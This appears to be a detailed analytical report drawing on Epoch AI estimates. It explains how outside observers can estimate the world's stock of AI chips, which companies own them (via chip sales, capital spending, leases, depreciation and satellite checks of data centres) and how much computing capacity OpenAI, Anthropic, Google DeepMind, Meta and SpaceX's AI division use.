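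The check is much worse at catching an undercount. If the estimate missed a million chips, their memory would show up as supply with no known buyer. Errors in the figures for how much memory or packaging each chip needs could also hide a wrong count.

When a buyer publishes nothing, a monitor could look for supply that the known buyers don't account for, although a gap in a single quarter may just be an error in timing. In the last quarter of 2024, the four American designers accounted for only 64% of the world's HBM, which left about $2.65 billion of memory with no buyer in the dataset. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM at the time, before American export controls took effect at the end of December. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the following quarter.

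Factories use memory and packaging before the finished chip is sold. Epoch AI assumes a gap of about eight weeks, so it assigns two thirds of the memory and packaging for chips sold in one quarter to the previous quarter.

An estimate based on revenue also has to add chips that exist but haven't brought in any revenue. Nvidia's balance sheet showed $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, divided into raw materials, unfinished goods and finished goods. Companies record inventory at cost, so a monitor should divide it by the cost of making a chip. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make, about a seventh of its selling price. The filing doesn't show which chips are in the inventory, so the monitor also has to guess the mix.

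A count of sales would miss these unsold chips, which can be numerous. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once the US government allowed the exports. An H200 has the same 8-bit rating as an H100, so this stock had more computing capacity than all the chips Huawei is thought to have made that year.

### The global total

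Epoch AI estimates that the six designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them that year. Nvidia accounted for over 13 million of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had earlier put the world total at more than 15 million. Epoch AI also revised its figures and added Cambricon between the two estimates, so the difference between them is not a count of new chips.

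The database gives 90% confidence intervals for particular chips and periods, and most span about a factor of two. The same spread in the total would mean a range of 14 million to 28 million H100e. The real range is probably narrower, because an overestimate for one chip can offset an underestimate for another. However, an error in the estimated prices of Nvidia's chips would affect most of the total.

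The total leaves out smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It still includes chips that have worn out or been retired. H100e measures rated speed, so chips totaling 20 million H100e may do more or less useful work than 20 million real H100s.

By December 2026 this total was also almost a year old. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the six months to October 2026 was about $197 billion. In the worked example, each billion dollars of this revenue corresponded to about 50,000 H100e. At that rate, Nvidia would have added almost 10 million H100e in half a year, so the world total has probably passed 30 million. This is a rough guess until someone works out 2026 chip prices and networking's share of the revenue.

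### When the chips start running

Chip makers record revenue on delivery, so a chip that counts as sold may not be in use yet. It may still have to be built into a server, shipped to a data centre, installed and connected to power. The time between the sale and the start of operation is called the deployment lag.

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has disclosed that installation took about three months. By late 2025 it said it could finish "within weeks". According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said its largest cloud customers had Rubin systems in production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took. Both companies want investors to think they are fast, and neither company's figures are an industry average. Epoch AI notes that detailed evidence is lacking and assumes a lag of six weeks to six months, with a middle value of about three months.

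If that middle value is right, the chips running at the end of 2025 were roughly those sold by the end of September. When sales are growing this quickly, the difference between chips sold and chips running is large. For example, Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the AI computing capacity Google owned at the end of the year was in operation.

Assuming a fixed lag between the sale of chips and their use can also mislead. In early 2025, many Blackwell racks overheated, and cloud companies that had already received them had to wait months to use them. During that period, sales figures overstated running capacity by more than usual.

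### Who the customers in the filings are

Nvidia's filings also disclose how much of its revenue comes from its largest direct customers, the companies that pay Nvidia itself. In the quarter to July 2024, four unnamed direct customers accounted for 46% of revenue. Most of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers and distributors, such as Dell and Supermicro, which resell the chips, so these four are not necessarily Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon.

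The companies that end up owning the chips are often indirect customers. Nvidia sometimes discloses their share of revenue too, but has to estimate it from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. In its annual report for the year to January 2024, it estimated that one indirect customer, probably Microsoft, accounted for about 19% of revenue.

Adding the shares of direct and indirect customers together would count some chips twice. If Microsoft buys Nvidia chips inside a Dell server, the sale counts toward both Dell's share of direct revenue and Microsoft's share of indirect revenue. A developer that rents the server from Microsoft doesn't appear in either figure.

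Large buyers can also stay below the 10% threshold for disclosure. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, so a customer could have spent $11 billion in three months without appearing in the filing. At the previous year's prices, that would have bought about half a million H100e.

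## Estimating what each company owns from its capital spending

A monitor can use buyers' financial accounts to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. The largest buyers report their capital spending every quarter.

Capital spending (capex) covers much more than chips. Companies buy whole systems rather than single processors, and an eight-chip server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars (Fortune, 2026). Capex also includes networking, power equipment, buildings, land and ordinary servers, such as those that store email. Amazon's capex also includes warehouses, as well as robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). None of the largest buyers discloses how much of its capex goes on AI chips.

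### What the headline figures include

Companies also define capex differently, mainly in how they treat leases. Suppose Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each take a ten-year finance lease on a $10 billion data centre. Microsoft would add the full $10 billion to its headline capex figure when the lease begins. Meta would add only the principal it repays, perhaps $1 billion a year. Amazon and Alphabet would add nothing, because their figures cover only purchases. None of the four counts operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent.

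| Company | Capex in 2025 | July to September 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | What the headline figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | $75.9 billion | About $220 billion | Purchases, minus sales of equipment and incentives |
| Microsoft | About $110 billion | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | Purchases and new finance leases |
| Alphabet | About $90 billion | $51.4 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion | Purchases |
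| Meta | $72.2 billion | $34.9 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion | Purchases and principal payments on finance leases |

Epoch AI approximated the 2025 figures for Microsoft and Alphabet, and Microsoft's may not follow the company's definition of capital spending. For 2026, Meta (2026) and Amazon (2026) state their definitions in their results releases. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) gives Alphabet's quarterly figure, and TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* gives Alphabet's forecast, which was about $190 billion until July.

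Amazon spends the most, and its total is the hardest to interpret. According to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, most of the $220 billion is for its cloud business, but "most" could mean 60% or 90%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave investors a more useful number when he said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year at that rate. He didn't say which chips, so a monitor can't convert the number to H100e with any confidence.

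Forecasts of capital spending are useful because companies publish them before spending the money, but they can be too high or too low. The investor and blogger Tunguz notes that in late 2025 Alphabet raised its forecast for that year from $85 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion. It spent roughly $90 billion, so the earlier forecast was too low.

Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 10% less than the $50 billion it had forecast, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and said its plans hadn't changed. If that is right, the shortfall reflects a delay rather than a decision to build less.

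### Splitting up Microsoft's $68 billion

Most large cloud companies break down their physical assets only once a year, but Microsoft and Meta do so every quarter. Epoch AI used Microsoft's note on property and equipment to see what the company added in the second half of 2025. The note gives the original purchase price of the assets Microsoft still holds, grouped into classes such as land, buildings and servers. Epoch AI compared the balances at the start and end of the half-year. The difference is what Microsoft added minus what it retired or sold.

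The total grew by $68 billion. Servers, network equipment and other IT made up 57% of the growth, or about $39 billion, and buildings made up 39%, or about $27 billion.

The split shows what kinds of assets Microsoft bought but not how it uses them. The $39 billion includes ordinary servers, and the filings don't give AI's share. Epoch AI concludes that AI drove the growth, but it bases that conclusion on comments from executives and analysts.

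Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of the AI share of Microsoft's new IT equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025. Microsoft's share would be about $11 billion, or some $22 billion over six months at that rate. More than half of the new IT equipment would then be Nvidia hardware.

Growth in assets also differs from capex. Microsoft's capex for the half-year was about $65 billion by Epoch AI's measure. Retirements reduced the asset total by roughly $13 billion, but the value of equipment received but not yet paid for rose by about $16 billion, so assets grew by $68 billion. The retired assets were probably mostly servers, which have shorter lives than buildings, so the 57% understates the share of Microsoft's capex that went on IT.

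That share can change quickly. In late 2025 Microsoft said that roughly half of its quarterly capex went on short-lived assets, mainly chips. A year later the share was about three quarters, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). Over that year, total quarterly capex rose 30%, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion, while spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Some of the extra money paid for more expensive memory rather than more machines.

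### Sharing out the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) estimates how many chips each large company owns. It divides the estimated number of chips sold among the buyers and uses capital spending mainly as a check.

Nvidia says its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among them. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle.

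Large buyers also get discounts, so they receive more chips for their money. If half of Nvidia's chips go to companies that pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price. Those companies then get 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies.

Epoch AI used capex to adjust its estimate of Meta's purchases from Nvidia. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the proportion of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen. This seemed unlikely while Meta was spending so heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for 2025 to 13%. It couldn't do the same for Google or Amazon, because both spend large sums on chips of their own design.

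CoreWeave has published chip counts and power capacity, which are better than capital spending for estimating what it owns. It ended 2023 with 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity, and 2024 with 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts. Each chip it added in 2024 therefore needed about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and network. CoreWeave stopped giving chip counts in 2025 but still reported megawatts, reaching 850 by the end of the year. From that, Epoch AI estimates that it had 781,000 H100e in operation. At typical rental prices, a fleet of that size would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

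At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave owned the equivalent of about 0.85 million H100 chips, including chips awaiting installation, and xAI about 0.55 million. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the large owners because they rented their computing capacity.

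Illegal buyers' holdings are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Many of these chips seem to have passed through server makers and small cloud companies in Asia, so they do not appear in the capital spending of the large American companies.

### What Meta got for $72 billion

Meta is a good test case because it buys most of its AI chips from Nvidia and has few warehouses. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta's fleet grew by 1.48 million H100e in 2025, from about 0.83 million to 2.31 million. Meta's capex that year was $72.2 billion, or about $49,000 per H100e added.

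The chips themselves cost far less. In the worked example for Nvidia's October 2025 quarter, customers paid $42 billion for 2.56 million H100e, or about $16,400 each. If Meta had spent all its capital spending on chips at that price, it would have bought 4.4 million H100e, three times Epoch AI's estimate.

Most of the gap is the cost of making the chips usable. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the peak power its computing equipment draws. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and construction, land and utilities for $12 billion.

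To apply these costs to Meta, a monitor needs to know how many H100e a megawatt can support. The data centre that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has 864 H100e per megawatt. CoreWeave's additions in 2025 come to about 1,090 per megawatt. Meta's new chips would need 1.7 gigawatts at the Abilene ratio and 1.4 gigawatts at CoreWeave's.

| Part of Meta's 2025 capex | Abilene ratio | CoreWeave ratio |
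|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $24 billion | $24 billion |
| Rest of the AI servers and network | $20 billion | $11 billion |
| Buildings, land and power for them | $21 billion | $16 billion |
| Everything else | $7 billion | $21 billion |
| Total | $72 billion | $72 billion |

The last $7 billion has to cover ordinary servers, offices and unfinished buildings. That seems low, so the CoreWeave ratio probably fits better. Meta may also have rented some buildings, which would lower its construction costs. The chip figure is somewhat uncertain too, since Meta bought Hopper chips early in the year at a higher price per H100e.

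The result makes Epoch AI's estimate of Meta's fleet look plausible but doesn't independently confirm it, because Epoch AI had already used Meta's capex to raise the estimate. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's sales to Meta directly from capex, it got a share of about 11% rather than 13%, which would mean Meta bought about 15% fewer Nvidia chips in 2025.

S&P Global (2026) reports that Microsoft said it added about a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Under the same cost model, with Epoch AI's prices, that would cost $38 billion. This is close to the growth in Microsoft's physical assets, which averaged $34 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025. The comparison is only rough, because Microsoft rents some of its buildings and may have meant the power of whole facilities rather than of the computers inside.

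### Chips and buildings outside the figure

A company can use a data centre without buying it. One way is through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that borrows money, buys the data centre and leases it to the company.

Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to such a venture. Under the terms Meta announced in October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the site for an initial four years, with options to extend, and guarantees the investors part of the site's value if Meta leaves early. Readers can look for such arrangements in the notes on leases, guarantees and "variable interest entities", the accounting term for many of these ventures.

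The $27 billion pays for buildings, power and cooling, so chips that Meta buys for Hyperion should still appear in its capex. As Meta moves more buildings into ventures like this one, it will spend less capex per chip. A monitor who keeps dividing Meta's capex by the 2025 figure of $49,000 per chip would underestimate the number of chips.

In Anthropic's case, the vehicle also owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes AI XPV Platform, a company that is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. A gigawatt of the newest TPUs is about 600,000 chips. Anthropic's capex doesn't include the purchase. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the $34.5 billion total is also a poor guide to how many chips are in place on a given date.

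Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. This is vendor-backed financing, in which a supplier uses its own credit to help a customer borrow. Broadcom doesn't lend the money or own the chips, so the deal doesn't show up in its capex either. But Broadcom records revenue when it sells the chips, so an estimate based on chip makers' sales would include them.

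Google gives similar support to the buildings. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, which they will rent to the cloud company Fluidstack for Anthropic's use. Google will cover part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The debt is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, not far from Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion for construction. Adding the project debt, Google's guarantees and Anthropic's lease payments together would count the same buildings three times.

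Leases that companies have signed but not begun are larger still. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion of such data-centre leases at Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. It also counted $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at those five companies, Nvidia and Broadcom. The purchase total probably counts some goods twice, since Google may have agreed to buy chips from Broadcom while Broadcom has agreed to buy the parts for them.

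Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that hadn't begun, almost twice its forecast capex for 2026, according to BTW Media. The leases start between its 2027 and 2033 financial years and run for one to 20 years. Microsoft doesn't say where the buildings are, how much power they have or how much of the total begins each year, so an outsider can't use it to forecast capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's commitments are even larger, at $1.08 trillion, and extend past 2031.

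### How long a server lasts on paper

Companies spread the cost of a server over its assumed useful life instead of deducting it all from profit when they buy it. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If a company buys $60 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, it charges $12 billion a year. If it assumes six years instead, the charge falls to $10 billion and yearly profit before tax is $2 billion higher, even though the company has the same machines and paid the same price for them.

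Companies assume different useful lives for their servers. Microsoft uses six years. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of many of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened that of some of its servers from six years to five. These choices affect the "net" value of equipment on the balance sheet, which is the price minus depreciation so far. The gross value, which Epoch AI used for Microsoft, is better for comparing fleets. A chip can keep running after its value on paper reaches zero, so a monitor shouldn't remove it from the count on that date.

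A change in useful life normally doesn't affect capex either, but Microsoft's latest change does. In July 2026 it lengthened the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years. Under American accounting rules, a lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies often take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a new building would have covered its whole assumed life before the change, but now covers only 60% of it. Many of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be classed as operating leases, which, unlike finance leases, it leaves out of capex.

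BTW Media reports that the accounting change cut Microsoft's capex forecast for 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although the company planned to invest as much as before. By late October the forecast was down to about $170 billion. The headline figures therefore show a cut of about $20 billion, but about $15 billion of it came from the new accounting. The change also removes buildings from the total, which explains part of the rise in the share going to chips.

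### Checking a single site

Company-wide estimates depend on many assumptions, so it helps to test them at one data centre. Epoch AI does this with satellite images, local permits and company statements.

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model, which uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

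Air quality permits are useful too, because most data centres have backup diesel generators and must declare their number and size. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. Permits also describe plans, which companies can change.

Converting a site's power into a number of chips requires assuming which chips it has. By Epoch AI's figures, 100 megawatts of IT power would run about 68,000 H100s or 44,000 B300s, and the B300s would amount to 112,000 H100e. Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a site has, so it infers them from its data on which companies own which chips. In those cases, the power estimate is a better independent check on a company's fleet than the chip estimate, which already relies on the ownership data.

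The evidence on Abilene is unusually good. Six sources give estimates of each building's power that range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. By September 2025 the site had about 250,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI, Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first nine months of that year, so about half of them would have gone to Abilene. That share is plausible for Oracle's largest project, although the comparison ignores the delay between buying chips and installing them.

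Capex can also show that a claim about a site is doubtful. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for the Abilene site. Epoch AI calculates that that many chips would cost about $20 billion, including networking. Oracle's capex for all its projects was only about $35 billion in the year to November 2025. The reported sum may have included a later expansion or other equipment.

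Site estimates can be wrong when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. As of 6 November 2026, its database covered about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%. Amazon's standard data centres are among the hardest to measure because they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

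## Estimating how much computing capacity each developer uses

Counting AI chips by owner doesn't show which developers use them. OpenAI rents almost all its capacity from cloud providers, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and several others. Google and Meta own very large fleets, but their AI laboratories share them with advertising systems and, at Google, with cloud customers. A monitor who credited Google DeepMind with every chip Google owns would overestimate the laboratory's capacity about threefold and include chips that Anthropic rents.

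Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing capacity five developers use: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI research division) and SpaceXAI (the former xAI). "Use" here means having the capacity available, even if some of the chips are idle.

Epoch AI gives each estimate a 90% interval. It assigns every uncertain input a range of likely values, recalculates the estimate many times with values drawn from those ranges, and takes the middle 90% of the results. The interval therefore depends on Epoch AI's judgment about the inputs, and it can't account for errors nobody anticipated.

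The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's running capacity at about 16 million H100e at that time, assuming chips take three months to install. Monitoring only these five developers would therefore miss more than half of that capacity.

### OpenAI's capacity from its electricity

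OpenAI has published a chart that puts its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, though OpenAI labelled the last figure an estimate. To convert gigawatts to H100e, Epoch AI has to decide what the gigawatts measure, which chips they power and how much electricity each chip needs.

OpenAI didn't say whether its figure was for IT power or for whole facilities, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance it meant IT power. If OpenAI meant whole facilities, the figure must be divided by between 1.1 and 1.7 to get the computers' share. Epoch AI prefers the IT power reading partly because technology companies usually quote IT power, and partly because the other reading gives just over 1 million H100e, which it finds surprisingly low. The second reason makes the estimate slightly less independent of what Epoch AI already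 believed.

Epoch AI also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way, and for errors in OpenAI's own figure, which Epoch thinks is a little more likely to be too low than too high. Its middle estimate is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and reportedly rents them on contracts that last several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that old chips stay in the fleet and that the chips added each year match Nvidia's sales mix, with a lag for deployment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a megawatt of Blackwells provides about 1,210 H100e.

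With those figures, 1,950 megawatts would provide 1.34 million H100e if every chip were a Hopper and 2.36 million if every chip were a Blackwell. Epoch AI's assumed mix, which includes some older A100s, averages about 890 H100e per megawatt:

1,950 megawatts × 890 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A longer deployment lag would lower the estimate, because Nvidia only began selling Blackwells around the end of 2024 and fewer of them would have been running a year later.

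### OpenAI's capacity from its cloud bill

The alternative is to estimate capacity from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by a rental price would give the average capacity over the year, which would be too low for December because the fleet is growing so fast. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much OpenAI was spending at the end of the year.

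If spending grew at a steady rate, it would have reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's result by this method is 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. Together, these figures imply the following price:

$24.4 billion ÷ (1.64 million H100e × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.70 per H100e-hour

The $1.70 figure is slightly more than the $1.30 to $1.60 that the research firm SemiAnalysis found for long-term rentals in August 2025. At $1.70, a monitor who used $16.3 billion without adjusting for growth would estimate only 1.1 million H100e.

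The bill comes from press reports, but leaked audited accounts give some support for its size. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes accounts in which OpenAI's 2025 costs were $34 billion, with close to half, or roughly $17 billion, paid to Microsoft. The match is loose, since those payments may cover more than computing, and OpenAI also rents computing capacity from other companies.

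### Why the two methods agree in one year and not the other

The two results for the end of 2025 differ by only 6%. A wrong assumption about whether OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling would affect only the power estimate, and an error in the rental price would affect only the spending estimate. Because the methods are vulnerable to different errors, their agreement supports reading the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power, which excludes cooling.

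For the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more. Epoch AI considers the results reasonably consistent because their intervals overlap. Still, the gap shows how much the spending method depends on the price OpenAI paid and how its spending rose during the year, neither of which OpenAI has disclosed.

The 506,000 figure implies a price of about $2.30 per H100e-hour. One-year H100 rentals cost around $3 an hour in 2023. If OpenAI was still paying that much under older contracts, the spending estimate would fall to almost exactly the power estimate. Alternatively, most of the growth in 2025 may have come late in the year, in which case OpenAI was spending less at the end of 2024 than a smooth curve suggests.

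The mismatch matters most for a monitor who wants to know how fast OpenAI's computing capacity is growing. It grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. The estimate of capacity at the end of 2025 is fairly well supported, but the growth rate isn't.

Epoch AI relies on the power method because OpenAI gave figures for the dates in question. Both methods probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Epoch AI thinks these chips could raise the estimate by up to about 25%, or more than 400,000 H100e. OpenAI can't move them to research, so a monitor studying training might exclude them, but one studying how widely the models run should include them.

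### Anthropic's capacity from a rival's memo

Anthropic hasn't published its capacity in gigawatts. Epoch AI relies instead on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A company raising money has a reason to understate a competitor's capacity, so Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Anthropic's fleet combines Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 uses about half the fleet's power, based on the size of Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic. A megawatt of Trainium2 provides about 750 H100e, against about 980 for the other chips. The average, about 865 H100e per megawatt, gives a total of 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Trainium2's assumed share has little effect on the total, since raising it from 20%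 to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus alone held about 470,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented chips elsewhere, so a total of around a million is plausible.

Anthropic's cloud bill fits the power estimates less well than OpenAI's does. The press put the bill at $6.8 billion for 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure that year, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The press figure is about 7% lower, so it was either an underestimate or covered slightly less spending.

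Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, and UA.News reports $5.6 billion for the second quarter. That leaves about $3.35 billion for the first quarter, or $13.4 billion a year. Anthropic was presumably spending no faster than that in December, so the estimated 1.19 million H100e would have cost at most $1.29 an hour each, compared with the $1.70 implied for OpenAI. This suggests that the estimate is, if anything, too high, though it could still be right because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's.

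Anthropic's spending became harder to convert into a number of chips later in 2026. FutureSearch puts third-quarter revenue at about $16.9 billion, with $1.70 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing. This implies computing spending of about $9.9 billion, 78% more than in the second quarter. That spending included the short-term compute that Rijo described, which Tom's Hardware notes usually costs more per unit, so capacity probably grew by less than 78%.

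Anthropic may also stop being an ordinary cloud customer. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. UA.News describes the Anthropic Direct programme, in which partners provide the land, power and daily operation, and Anthropic leases the capacity. As the programme grows, the lease notes in Anthropic's own accounts should become a better source on its capacity.

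### Google DeepMind's share of Google

Alphabet doesn't disclose how many chips DeepMind uses. Epoch AI starts with its estimate that Google owned the equivalent of 4.98 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. It reduces this to 3.42 million that were running, then has to guess DeepMind's share.

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that "around half" of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. She didn't make clear whether she was measuring compute in electricity, money or computing speed. Even a precise split wouldn't show how much DeepMind uses, because its work takes up part of the cloud half and part of the internal half. Google Cloud runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers as well as renting chips to other companies.

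Epoch AI's middle guesses are that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

Its full model gives 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.01 million to 2.55 million.

Epoch AI estimates how much of the cloud half went to serving Gemini to businesses by comparing Google with its competitors. Google seems to sell less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does, and Anthropic probably used under a million H100e to serve all its customers. Serving Gemini to businesses therefore probably also took less than a million H100e, out of up to 2 million in the cloud half.

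One clue about the internal half is an expense line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. Alphabet says the line mainly reflects shared AI research and development, but it also includes philanthropy, some legal costs and fines. Epoch AI estimates that AI research accounted for $15 billion to $20 billion a year by the end of 2025.

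Converting this spending into a number of chips takes two more guesses. If half of the $17.5 billion a year went on computing, and Google's own chips cost it $1 per H100e-hour, the money would pay for about 1 million H100e for research alone. Epoch AI thinks that may be too high, since much of the money could have gone on staff and data. It treats the expense line as weak evidence that DeepMind's share is large and leaves the figure out of its model.

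These clues are hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis estimates that about 40% of Google's computing goes to training at DeepMind. If half goes to Google Cloud, only 10% is left for consumer Gemini, search, advertising, YouTube and everything else. At least one of the two figures probably doesn't measure what it seems to measure.

Even if Google disclosed DeepMind's exact share of its running chips, estimates of DeepMind's computing capacity would still be imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that Google is running 2.6 million to 4.6 million H100e, so the high estimate for DeepMind would be about 1.7 times the low one.

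### Meta's split between research and recommendations

Meta's AI chips also run recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are large AI models and support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them a lot of computing capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that 1.72 million of Meta's 2.31 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. It assigns 52% of them to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds about 90,000 that Meta may have rented. The result is 996,000 H100e, with an interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

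The 52% is largely a guess, and Epoch AI calls its range for the share "vibe-sy". Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capex would go to its "core business" rather than generative AI. The laboratory's share of the AI spending could still be more than half, because the core business also includes spending that has nothing to do with AI. For example, if 30% of capex went on non-AI assets and 21% on recommendation systems, the core business would receive 51% of capex, and 70% of the AI spending could still go to generative AI.

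Industry analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50% to 60% of Meta's chips ran recommendation systems. SemiAnalysis estimates that Meta's AI laboratory received about half of the chips added that year. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the laboratory more computing capacity per researcher than any rival, but he didn't say how many people count as researchers, so his promise can't be used to estimate the number of chips.

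The evidence for 2024 includes a firmer lower limit on the share of Meta's computing capacity used for AI research. Meta said it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models, when it owned roughly 800,000 H100e in all. This rules out a very small share, which Meta's capex figures can't do.

### SpaceX's capacity from chip counts and depreciation

SpaceX is the easiest of the five to measure. It owns most of the chips its AI division uses, and they are nearly all in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In its May 2026 prospectus, SpaceX stated that the two sites together provide about 1 gigawatt of computing power.

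SpaceX and xAI have also given chip counts. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, together equivalent to 276,000 H100s. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 278,000 H100s, for a total of 554,000 H100 equivalents.

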